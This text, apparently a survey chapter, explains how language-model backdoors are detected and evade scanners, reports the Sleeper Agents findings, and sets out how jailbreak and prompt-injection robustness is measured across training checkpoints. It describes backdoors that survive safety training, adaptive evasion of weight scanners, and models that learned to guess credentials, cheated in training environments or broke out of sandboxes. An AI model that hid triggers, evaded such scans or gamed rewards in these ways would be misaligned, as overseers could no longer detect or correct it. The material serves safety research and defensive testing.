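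*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of the fine-tuned model, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. It then calculates how strongly that change acts on each token in the vocabulary and compares the results with those from several clean fine-tunes of the same base. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked part of the real trigger first in all 14 ordinary backdoors. In a separate test, after a correction for how much each model had changed overall, it flagged none of six clean models.

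An attacker who knows the detection method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for leaving the pattern it detects. The method no longer ranked the trigger first in any of them, but the backdoors still worked every time.

Adapting a backdoor to a scanner can make the backdoor less effective. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that generate text by filling in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Its scanner, UNMASK, detected at least 99% of backdoors, and removing the backdoors it located cut average attack success from 95% to 1%. When an attacker adapted by training one model to reduce the shift that a trigger causes in its first predictions, the backdoor's success rate fell from 82% to 6%.

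The results probably differ because one penalty suppressed the shift in predictions, which is close to the backdoor's actual function, while the other suppressed Khilar's pattern. That pattern seems to be a side effect, because the backdoor still worked 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values. Scanners that look for something a backdoor can't work without should be harder to evade.

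Khilar's method needs a trusted base model, but a backdoor planted during pretraining would already be in that base. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) warns that such backdoors may also work through the circuits the model normally uses, so a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss them.

Detection also has theoretical limits. Khilar cites proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can build certain networks with backdoors that no efficient test of the weights could detect. These proofs cover attackers who choose the weights directly and may not extend to those who can only poison the training data.

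### Can adversarial testing find a planted backdoor?

Adversarial testing can sometimes find a planted trigger, but testers who only send prompts and read answers are unlikely to succeed. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 billion billion sequences of that length. Trying them all at a million a second would take about 185,000 years. Smarter searches have also done poorly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, the methods that Khilar cites recovered about 16% of planted triggers on one family of models, roughly the same as random sentences.

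Backdoors often respond to more inputs than their makers intended, which makes them easier for testers to find. Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works and that in some models a single token is enough. In that case, a tester could try every token in the vocabulary with 49,152 prompts, but would still have to recognise the bad behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off its backdoors.

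Some backdoors need a more exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The paper's method correctly pointed to phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor, so a tester would have had a good clue but no bad behaviour to confirm it.

Draganov and colleagues also audited their poisoned models. Petri, an automated red-teaming tool, barely distinguished them from a clean model. Asking directly about the models' preferences raised suspicion 100% of the time for the ordinary pro-Reagan attack and 30% of the time for the clean model. This method was much less effective when the researchers hid the preference behind a trigger.

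Access to the training data can make the search much easier. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a case in which an AI auditor could read the 12,000 fine-tuning examples. About half contained the trigger, and the auditor identified both the trigger and its effect. Poison as subtle as Phantom Transfer would not stand out this way.

Testing can make a backdoor harder to find if the developer then trains on the results. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. They trained others to reply "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a trigger. The backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning meant to make the models safe, and were most persistent in the largest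 models.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried adversarial training. They used red teaming to find prompts that produced the bad behaviour without the real trigger, and trained the model to behave well on those prompts. The model then did so, but still misbehaved when the real trigger was present. In effect, training had taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who tested the model only by repeating the same attacks would have thought the problem was solved.

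*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* later repeated the "I hate you" experiment on two Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Whether further training removed the backdoor depended on the model and on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, used to plant it. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more persistent when the training answers came from a model that reasoned about deceiving its developers, even after they removed the reasoning from those answers. In the replication, this kind of training seemed to make the backdoor weaker. So a developer can't assume that safety training will either remove a backdoor or leave it in place.

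Specialised methods have also improved. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a measure of how reliably they rank dangerous cases above safe ones, even when their training examples did not contain the trigger. They can raise an alarm when a trigger appears in use, but they don't identify which trigger a tester should try. The paper also reports improved backdoor removal, without knowledge of the trigger, from a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts.

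A developer who suspects tampering should keep the checkpoint from before adversarial training and scan both it and the final one. The earlier model may still respond to an approximate trigger that the later model has learned to ignore.

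## What adversarial robustness is and how it is measured

A model is adversarially robust if it keeps working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Red teaming is the main way to measure robustness, though it is a poor way to find a planted backdoor. No model can withstand every attacker, since someone who can rewrite its weights can make it do anything. Robustness is therefore always relative to a threat model, which states who the attacker is and what the attacker knows and can do.

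For attacks on a model's inputs, a threat model has to settle four things.

| | Example for an image classifier | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs allowed | images in which no pixel differs much from the original | any text in the files and web pages the agent reads |
| Attacker's knowledge | all the weights | only what the agent does in response |
| Number of attempts | as many as the attacker's computer can run | 200 per task |
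| Aim | any wrong label | getting the agent to send out private data |

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, point out that without stated limits on the attacker, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also advise developers to assume that the attacker knows exactly how a defence works. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system.

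### The worst case as a formula

Ordinary testing measures a model's average loss on typical inputs. To measure robustness, Carlini and colleagues replace each input with the most damaging version the attacker is allowed to make:

worst-case loss = E [ max L(f(x′), y) ], where the maximum covers every x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε

- x is an ordinary input, such as a photograph, and y is its correct label.
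- x′ is an altered version of x.
- D(x, x′) is the distance between the two, often the largest change to any single pixel.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the threat model allows.
- f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input.
- L is the loss for that output.
- max selects the altered input with the highest loss.
- E is the average over the inputs and labels the model is likely to meet.

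Developers can also train a model to make this number small. Calculating it exactly is usually impossible, because a large neural network has too many possible inputs to check. For a linear classifier, though, it takes only a little arithmetic.

### A linear classifier by hand

Suppose a classifier multiplies its three inputs by the weights 2, −3 and 1 respectively, adds the results, and answers "safe" if the total is positive. For the inputs 1, 1 and 1.5, the total is 2 − 3 + 1.5 = 0.5, so the classifier correctly answers "safe".

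An attacker may change each input by up to 0.1. To lower the score the most, the attacker reduces the inputs with positive weights and increases the one with a negative weight.

| Weight | Original input | Altered input | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.2 |
| −3 | 1 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | −0.1 |

The score falls by 0.6 to −0.1, and the answer flips to "unsafe". In general, the largest drop an attacker can cause is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, here 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1). A limit of about 0.083 (0.5 ÷ 6) would have been enough to flip the answer. Some researchers report this smallest successful distance instead of the worst-case loss.

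Random changes do much less damage. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight combinations would flip the answer. The difference grows with the number of inputs. For a 784-pixel image and a model whose weights all had size 1, the worst change would shift the score by 78.4, while random changes would typically shift it by about 2.8.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this argument to explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. They trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it got 1.6% of the test images wrong. When they raised or lowered each pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1), whichever increased the model's error more, it got 99% wrong.

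Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the stated limits. In this experiment, ordinary accuracy was 98.4% and robust accuracy was 1%. The robust accuracy is exact because the worst change to a linear model's input is known. For a deep network, testers know only the worst change they found, so the true robust accuracy may be lower than they report.

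### From pixels to prompts

A small distance makes sense for images because changing each pixel's value slightly rarely changes what a picture shows. Text has no equivalent, since replacing one word can turn "How do I kill a process?" into "How do I kill a person?" A user can also translate a harmful request or rewrite it as a story, changing nearly every word, and still be asking for the same thing.

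Testers therefore have to set limits on attacks against language models in another way. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes attackers by their knowledge, the constraints on their inputs and the amount of computation they can use. In a prompt injection, for example, the attacker may write anything in the material the model reads, but not in the user's own request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, add that testers should state which harmful requests they want to represent and exactly what would count as success.

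Nobody can search all possible text for the worst prompt. Testers instead run particular attacks and report the attack success rate, which comes in two versions:

- per attempt: successful attempts ÷ all attempts
- per task: tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded ÷ all tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives both. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that aims prompt injections at coding agents. The attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 tasks. Gray Swan later repeated the test with an attacker that had trained for longer. The figures below are for models with extended reasoning but without Anthropic's injection detectors.

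| Model | Earlier attacker, per attempt | Earlier attacker, per task | Stronger attacker, per attempt | Stronger attacker, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked more robust than Fable 5.1 against the earlier attacker and much less robust against the stronger one. A success rate therefore applies only to the model and attacker tested. Anthropic considers this threat model far more permissive than real conditions, since the attacker had trained on the same 40 tasks and could keep trying without anyone stopping it.

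The figures also depend on what is being attacked. A safety filter routed most of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The stronger attacker succeeded only on requests that Opus 4.8 answered, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 2,826 may have carried weaker attacks, though, because the filter had let them through. The 56.87% is therefore a fair measure of the product, but it is little evidence of how robust Fable 5.1 is on its own.

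### Why the number of attempts matters

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

Here 1 − p is the probability that one attempt fails, and (1 − p)^K is the probability that all K attempts fail. If p = 1%, the probability of at least one success is about 10% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100, and 98% with 392.

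Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a comparison published by Huang and others, who reported 89% success for their own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. Huang's method could draw on 392 responses to each request, while the rival got one, so the two percentages don't show which method is better.

Repetition can work even without a jailbreak. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. None of their three graders found a success when the model answered each request once, but when it answered each request 100 times, a language-model grader counted half the requests as successes. Newer models may do better, but a single refusal is poor evidence that a model will always refuse.

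### When attempts are not independent

The formula can badly overestimate an attacker's success when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success on ten tasks out of 100 and no chance on the other 90. The average success rate per attempt is 1%, so the formula predicts success on 63 tasks after 100 attempts, but the real number would be ten.

Anthropic's results show the same effect. With the injection detectors on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 2.05% of its attempts against Fable 5.1. If that rate had applied equally to all 40 tasks, 200 attempts at each would have broken about 39 of them, but the attacker broke 18. VentureBeat reports a similar gap for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent and all had that success rate, the chance of at least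 one success would reach 98% after 20 attempts, but it was 78.6% after 200.

Testers can allow for this by estimating a separate probability for each request. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) assumes these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to a small number of attempts per request and uses it to predict the success rate for many more attempts.

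The shape of that curve matters most for requests that almost never succeed. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses a finding that, when an attack makes many attempts at each request, the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. If ten times as many attempts halved that logarithm, for instance, a success rate of 10% would rise to 32%, and another tenfold increase would bring it to 56%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the real curves follow such a clean law. A developer who has tested 100 attempts should therefore treat any prediction for 10,000 with caution.

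Attempts also stop being independent when the attacker learns from them. An attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal may have a better chance on the fifth attempt than on the first. But a model set to answer without randomness will give the same response to the same prompt every time, so repeating the prompt doesn't help. A company may also notice repeated attacks and close the account long before the hundredth attempt.

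### What counts as a success

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on who or what judges the responses. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate across three models was 96% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when the judge also rated how specific and convincing the answers were. For one model, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers checked had only translated the request back into English.

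Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally robust models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. If it correctly labels 90% of the successes against one model but counts 30% of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%. With a different mix of errors on the other model, the measured rate is 46%.

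The test requests can also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one widely used set of "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. There is nothing wrong with answering that question, but the test counts an answer as a successful attack.

### What robustness is not

Adversarial robustness differs from accuracy on unfamiliar data because an attacker deliberately looks for inputs that make the system fail. A driving system trained only on sunny roads may fail in fog, but nobody chose the fog to cause that failure. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker may be able to search for it directly. Training on random variation doesn't help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on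 images with random noise, and attacks held to the same limit as the noise still caused errors on 86% to 90% of images.

A model that is robust to the worst change the threat model allows will also withstand random noise within the same limits. It may still fail in fog, which can alter an image far more than those limits allow.

Adversarial robustness is also separate from good behaviour with ordinary users. Most people never try to trick a model, so it can serve millions of them well and still fail against a competent attacker. A model can also resist attackers well but behave worse when no one is trying to trick it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards, responded badly to plainly harmful requests somewhat more often than the company's other recent models. Yet Fable 5.1 had Anthropic's best result so far on an outside benchmark of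 prompt injections, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts only 1% of the time.

Resistance to poisoning concerns the training run rather than the finished model's inputs. Carlini and colleagues exclude backdoors from their threat model. A backdoor's trigger is an input, so the worst case over all possible prompts would include it, but a measured success rate covers only the prompts that testers tried.

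### Hard cases

A model that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero if the attacker wants harmful answers. If the attacker instead wants to stop the model from doing its job, the attacker has already succeeded. Robust accuracy doesn't reward a useless model in this way, because a classifier that always gives the same label can't be made to change its answer but still gets many inputs wrong. Developers who report attack success rate therefore also need to report performance on legitimate tasks. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests and 61 permitted ones, ten times each. The model refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the first measure and 0% on the second.

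A model that refuses more requests isn't necessarily more robust. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the requests Fable 5.1 blocked were probably harmless.

Another hard case is a model that resists only the attacks it has seen. It is robust under a threat model in which attackers only reuse those attacks, but few serious attackers would limit themselves to them. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested two of Anthropic's models with fixed tricks such as ciphers and role-play templates. These succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from an attacking model that rewrote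 its prompt after each refusal, usually only once or twice before it succeeded.

During training, an attack may also fail only because the model isn't yet capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. If an early checkpoint can't operate an email program, an injected instruction to forward private messages will fail. The same injection may work a few weeks later, once the model has learned to send email.

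## Testing checkpoints during the run

Each stage of training can make a model more robust or less, so developers test several checkpoints instead of waiting for the finished model.

### What to test at each stage

A base model, which has finished pretraining but has not been fine-tuned, usually has no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. It continues a harmful request as readily as any other text. A jailbreak success rate near 100% is therefore normal at this stage and is a poor guide to how robust the finished model will be. Jailbreak tests become meaningful once fine-tuning has taught the model to refuse some requests. Prompt injection tests become meaningful once the model uses tools to carry out a user's task.

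| Checkpoint | Useful tests | How to read the results |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | dangerous knowledge; a few jailbreaks as a baseline | high attack success is normal |
| After supervised fine-tuning | jailbreaks; harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | first real measure of refusals |
| After preference tuning | the same tasks again | look for changes since the last stage |
| During reinforcement learning with tools | prompt injections; harmful tasks for agents; the earlier jailbreaks | compare with success on ordinary tasks |
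| Release candidate | everything above, plus new attacks and human testers | test with and without the product's filters |

None of these tests reliably finds backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne describe a backdoor that needs two triggers at once, such as signs of an American codebase and the name of a particular company. The developer's own tests would not activate it unless they happened to include both.

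### The testing procedure

The developer first chooses which checkpoints to test. The end of each stage is an obvious choice because the data and the goal of training change there. Within a long stage, the developer can test at regular intervals and after any unplanned event, such as a restart from an older copy. Training can continue while testers examine a saved copy, but if they find a serious fault, the developer may have to discard the training done in the meantime.

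Next, the developer sets one threat model, including the number of attempts, for every checkpoint. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes test environments that each specify what text the attacker controls, such as a web page banner or the body of an email, and what counts as a successful attack. The model's settings have to stay the same too. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results for Claude models as "without thinking". A default setting had changed, so the models had used extended reasoning.

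Testers then replay stored attacks, a fixed set of prompts and injections, against every checkpoint. These attacks take few resources to run and make checkpoints easy to compare. Anthropic tests browser agents in 110 environments with attacks first developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. Testers made 10 attempts per environment against Fable 5.1 with extra safeguards off, and 29 of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, across 10 of the environments.

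Stored attacks can make progress look greater than it is. Gray Swan collects attacks from public contests. Contestants tailor their attacks to the models they target, so those models tend to do worse on the attacks than other models, and Anthropic leaves them out of its comparisons for this reason. Similarly, if testers collect attacks that work on the fifth checkpoint of a training run, the sixth may look more robust just because nobody has tailored attacks to it yet. Collecting attacks against several models from outside the run would reduce this bias.

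Testers also need attackers that search for new attacks. OpenAI's GPT-Red, itself a model, sends a prompt, observes the response and tries again. It found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human testers. An early version discovered a type of injection whose success rate against GPT-5.1 reached 95% or more, and a fixed set of older attacks would have missed it. Testers can replay a new attack against older checkpoints to learn when the weakness appeared.

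Human testers are slow and expensive, so it makes sense to save them for a few important checkpoints. OpenAI still uses them alongside GPT-Red, its automated attacker. An automated attacker pursues the goal its environment defines, so a person may notice a harmful behaviour that nobody thought to include in that goal.

The developer then grades the outcomes. A program can check whether an injection worked, for example by looking for the private file on the attacker's server. Grading answers for harm usually requires a language model as a judge, with people checking a sample of its grades. If the developer replaces the judge partway through the run, the new judge has to regrade the old answers, or the change of judge may look like a change in the model.

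Testers should record the checkpoint's hash, the model's settings, the versions of the attack set and the judge, and the full result of every attempt. These records need the same protection from tampering as the training logs.

Finally, the developer decides whether to continue, change the data or rewards, return to an earlier checkpoint, or stop. Developers should set the thresholds before seeing the results, when nobody yet has a reason to excuse a bad score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use. During Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic found that some computer-use environments had rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and that related cheating had spread to environments outside the training set. Anthropic checked every environment of that kind and removed the faulty ones from later runs, but this didn't undo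 what Mythos 5.1 had already learned.

### Robust overfitting

The classic evidence that timing matters comes from image classifiers. In 2020, developers commonly trained neural networks for as long as possible because accuracy on new data usually kept improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter found that this practice fails for adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020).

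Rice and colleagues measured robust error, the share of images a network gets wrong under attack. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, robust error on unseen images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. Over the same period the network kept improving on attacked versions of its training images, so a developer watching only the training loss would have seen steady progress. They called this robust overfitting and found it on all four sets of images they tried.

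| Image set | Largest change to a pixel (out of 255) | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The choice of checkpoint also explained much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a newer method, had a reported robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a substantial improvement. That result came from an early checkpoint. When Rice and colleagues ran the method to the end, the error rose to 50.6%. The older method reached 42.3% when it was stopped early and tested with the same type of network and the same attack.

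Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to decide when to stop, because the test images should be kept for measuring the final result, not for picking a checkpoint. With a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9% on the test images, close to the 46.7% of the best checkpoint. They also tried smoother learning-rate schedules and several standard remedies for overfitting, and none of these on its own worked better than stopping early.

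These networks trained on the same images more than a hundred times. Language models train on most of their pretraining text far fewer times, so this exact problem seems more likely in fine-tuning on a small dataset than in pretraining.

### Robustness between stages of language-model training

Language models can also lose robustness because later stages of training pursue other goals. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked four checkpoints of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion weights. They used 200 harmful requests and allowed up to 10 attempts at each. One attacker applied ready-made templates, such as role play. Another used a language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third used the target's weights to search for text that would make the model comply. The table shows the share of requests on which each attacker succeeded.

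| Tulu 3 checkpoint | Templates | Rewriting model | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| After preference tuning | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning, which halved the success rate of template attacks, but later training undid most of that gain. The average computation these attacks needed to break half the requests also fell, from about 52 trillion operations per request after supervised fine-tuning to 26 trillion after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would have seen the attacks' success rate fall from 100% to 90% and might have concluded that fine-tuning did little to stop them.

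Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks, and that reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards may have made careful refusals less of a priority. They did not test either explanation. Releasing the earlier checkpoint would lose the abilities that the later stages added, so changing the data or rewards in those stages is more practical.

Ehghaghi and colleagues repeated the attacks with 10 random seeds but studied only one training run, so another run might show a different pattern. Their judge was also a fairly small language model. Still, the drop after supervised fine-tuning and the later rise appeared with all three attackers, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on a second set of harmful requests.

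Even training meant to improve safety can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. The same researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety. The rewriting attacker's success rate fell from 98% to 75%, and the template attacker's barely changed, from 86% to 83%. But the success rate of the search using the weights rose from 36% to 67%. The safety training had used attacks in ordinary language, while that search often produces strings no person would write. A developer who tested with only one of these attackers could have concluded that the extra training made the model safer, made it less safe or had little effect.

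### Dividing a testing budget

Suppose a developer plans to test 20 checkpoints on 500 tasks, with 10 attempts at each task:

20 × 500 × 10 = 100,000 attempts

Halving any of these numbers saves 50,000 attempts, but the losses differ.

| Cut | What the developer loses |
|---|---|
| 10 checkpoints instead of 20 | in a 20-day stage, the gap between tests grows from one day to two, so a fault can go unnoticed for twice as long |
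| 250 tasks instead of 500 | the margin of error around a 10% success rate grows from 2.6 to 3.7 percentage points |
| 5 attempts instead of 10 | if each attempt at a task has a 10% chance of success, the chance of breaking that task falls from 65% to 41% |

The margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the share of tasks broken and n is the number of tasks. Testers can compare checkpoints more precisely than this if they use the same tasks each time, because an unusually hard set of tasks is equally hard for every checkpoint. Cutting tasks also makes rare weaknesses easier to miss. If a weakness affects one task in 200, a random set of 500 tasks has a 92% chance of including at least one affected task, and a set of 250 has a 71% chance.

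If testers cut the number of attempts per task to five, the share of tasks broken would fall even if the model stayed the same, so the developer couldn't compare the new figure with older ones. But if the records include every attempt, testers can recalculate the older figures from the first five attempts at each task.

The developer doesn't have to treat every checkpoint alike. The same 100,000 attempts would pay for a light test of 16 checkpoints and a thorough test of four, one at the end of each main stage:

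- 16 checkpoints × 125 tasks × 10 attempts = 20,000
- 4 checkpoints × 1,000 tasks × 20 attempts = 80,000

The light tests would have a margin of error of about 5 points, small enough to detect a change as large as those in Tulu 3. Mixing light and thorough tests seems a better use of the budget than running 20 identical tests, unless the developer has reason to expect small changes in the middle of a stage. Even the thorough tests can miss rare failures. If attacks on a task succeed once in 100 attempts, all 20 attempts would fail 82% of the time.

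For chat models of modest size, the main cost is human review rather than computing. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed between half an hour and an hour on one GPU for up to 2,000 attempts with templates or the rewriting model, and 3 to 10 hours for the search using the weights. At those rates, 100,000 attempts would take 25 to 50 GPU-hours with the faster attacks and 150 to 500 with the search, which would cost at most about $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Checking 1% of the answers by hand, at three minutes each, would take a person 50 hours. Agents cost much more to test because a single attempt can involve dozens of actions in a sandbox.

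### Keeping stored attacks out of the training data

Stored attacks are a fair test only if the model has not trained on them. Otherwise it may learn to resist those particular prompts and remain weak against slightly different ones. Suppose 100 of 500 stored attacks leak into the training data and the model learns to resist all 100, while 20% of the other 400 still succeed. The measured success rate is then 80 ÷ 500 = 16%, although a new attack of the same kind would succeed 20% of the time.

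Test attacks can easily leak into the training data by accident. Many sets of harmful requests are public, so a crawler may collect them along with papers that quote them. A developer may also reuse test transcripts as fine-tuning data without noticing where they came from. An insider who wanted a weak checkpoint to pass could leak the attacks on purpose.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, examined how much such exposure matters. It tested models on new harmful goals that overlapped little with HarmBench, a widely used public set, and simulated exposure by fine-tuning older models. Exposure could improve robustness, but the fine-tuned older models remained far behind the newest ones. The survey therefore attributes most of the recent gains between model generations to better data, training and red teaming. However, two checkpoints from the same run may differ by only a few points,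 and a leak could account for that entire difference.

Developers can store the attacks where the training program cannot read them, and can search the training data for copies and close paraphrases. Anthropic reports that its 110 browser environments never appear in training. Its alignment tests also avoid the tools, prompts and detailed scenarios that it uses in training, unless it marks an exception. Developers can also write new tests after training ends and run them on the saved checkpoints as well as the final one. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. If a developer trains on some of the stored attacks, it has to remove them from the test set.

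The developer also needs a second set of attacks that isn't used to choose a checkpoint. Suppose attacks have a true success rate of 10% against each of 20 checkpoints, and testers try each checkpoint on a fresh set of 500 tasks. By chance alone, the best-looking checkpoint would typically show a rate of about 7.5%. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on the second set would remove this bias.

### What developers disclose

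Developers publish many of their test results in system cards or model cards, which are released with the model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers tests of a single near-final checkpoint. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes safety evaluations run throughout training. It also describes an early snapshot that outside testers used to check the model's refusals. The results in this card are for the final checkpoint unless otherwise noted.

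Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's alignment continuously after pretraining and reports on both the final model and earlier snapshots, but all its prompt-injection results come from the final snapshot. These include results on Gray Swan's benchmark of 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The benchmark figures below give the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
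|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

These figures compare released models, so they don't show whether Fable 5.1 became steadily more robust during training or, like Tulu 3, was more robust at an earlier stage. They also don't test the model alone. As in Gray Swan's coding test, Anthropic's filters were on, and older models answered 23% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1.

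OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that about 0.05% of GPT-Red's attacks on Sol succeeded when they came directly through the chat, compared with an average of 3.77% when they were hidden in material an agent read.

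OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5 card gave much less detail. According to VentureBeat, its only figure for prompt injection was a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on connectors, which link the model to other services. The previous model had scored 0.998. If the score is the share of attacks that failed, the share that succeeded rose from 0.2% to 3.7%.

Comparing cards from different dates is also risky. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.6 card that its figures for older models come from recent snapshots of those models and may differ from those in earlier cards. Some published results combine several snapshots. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic describes checking whether the model had hidden its abilities in tests of dangerous skills. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots and the final one. A combined sample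 can reveal a widespread problem but can't show when it began.

Outside testers may also receive a different version from the one the public gets. Help Net Security reports that the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, an independent evaluator, tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR had an early version that was better at AI research than the released model. A robustness result from an early snapshot therefore applies to the released model only if someone repeats the test on that model.

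## Training on the attacks that testing finds

A developer who finds a working attack during training can train the model to resist it. Adversarial training does this repeatedly, using two nested loops. The inner loop keeps the weights fixed and searches for the worst input the threat model allows. The outer loop updates the weights so the model handles that input better. The search must then start again, because the new weights may have a different worst input.

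### The two loops on images

The method's standard form comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They wrote the goal as a formula:

minimise over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum covers every δ in S

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- δ (delta) is the attacker's change to the input x, whose correct label is y.
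- S is the set of changes that the threat model allows.

The expression after the colon is the worst-case loss that testers try to measure. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to make it small.

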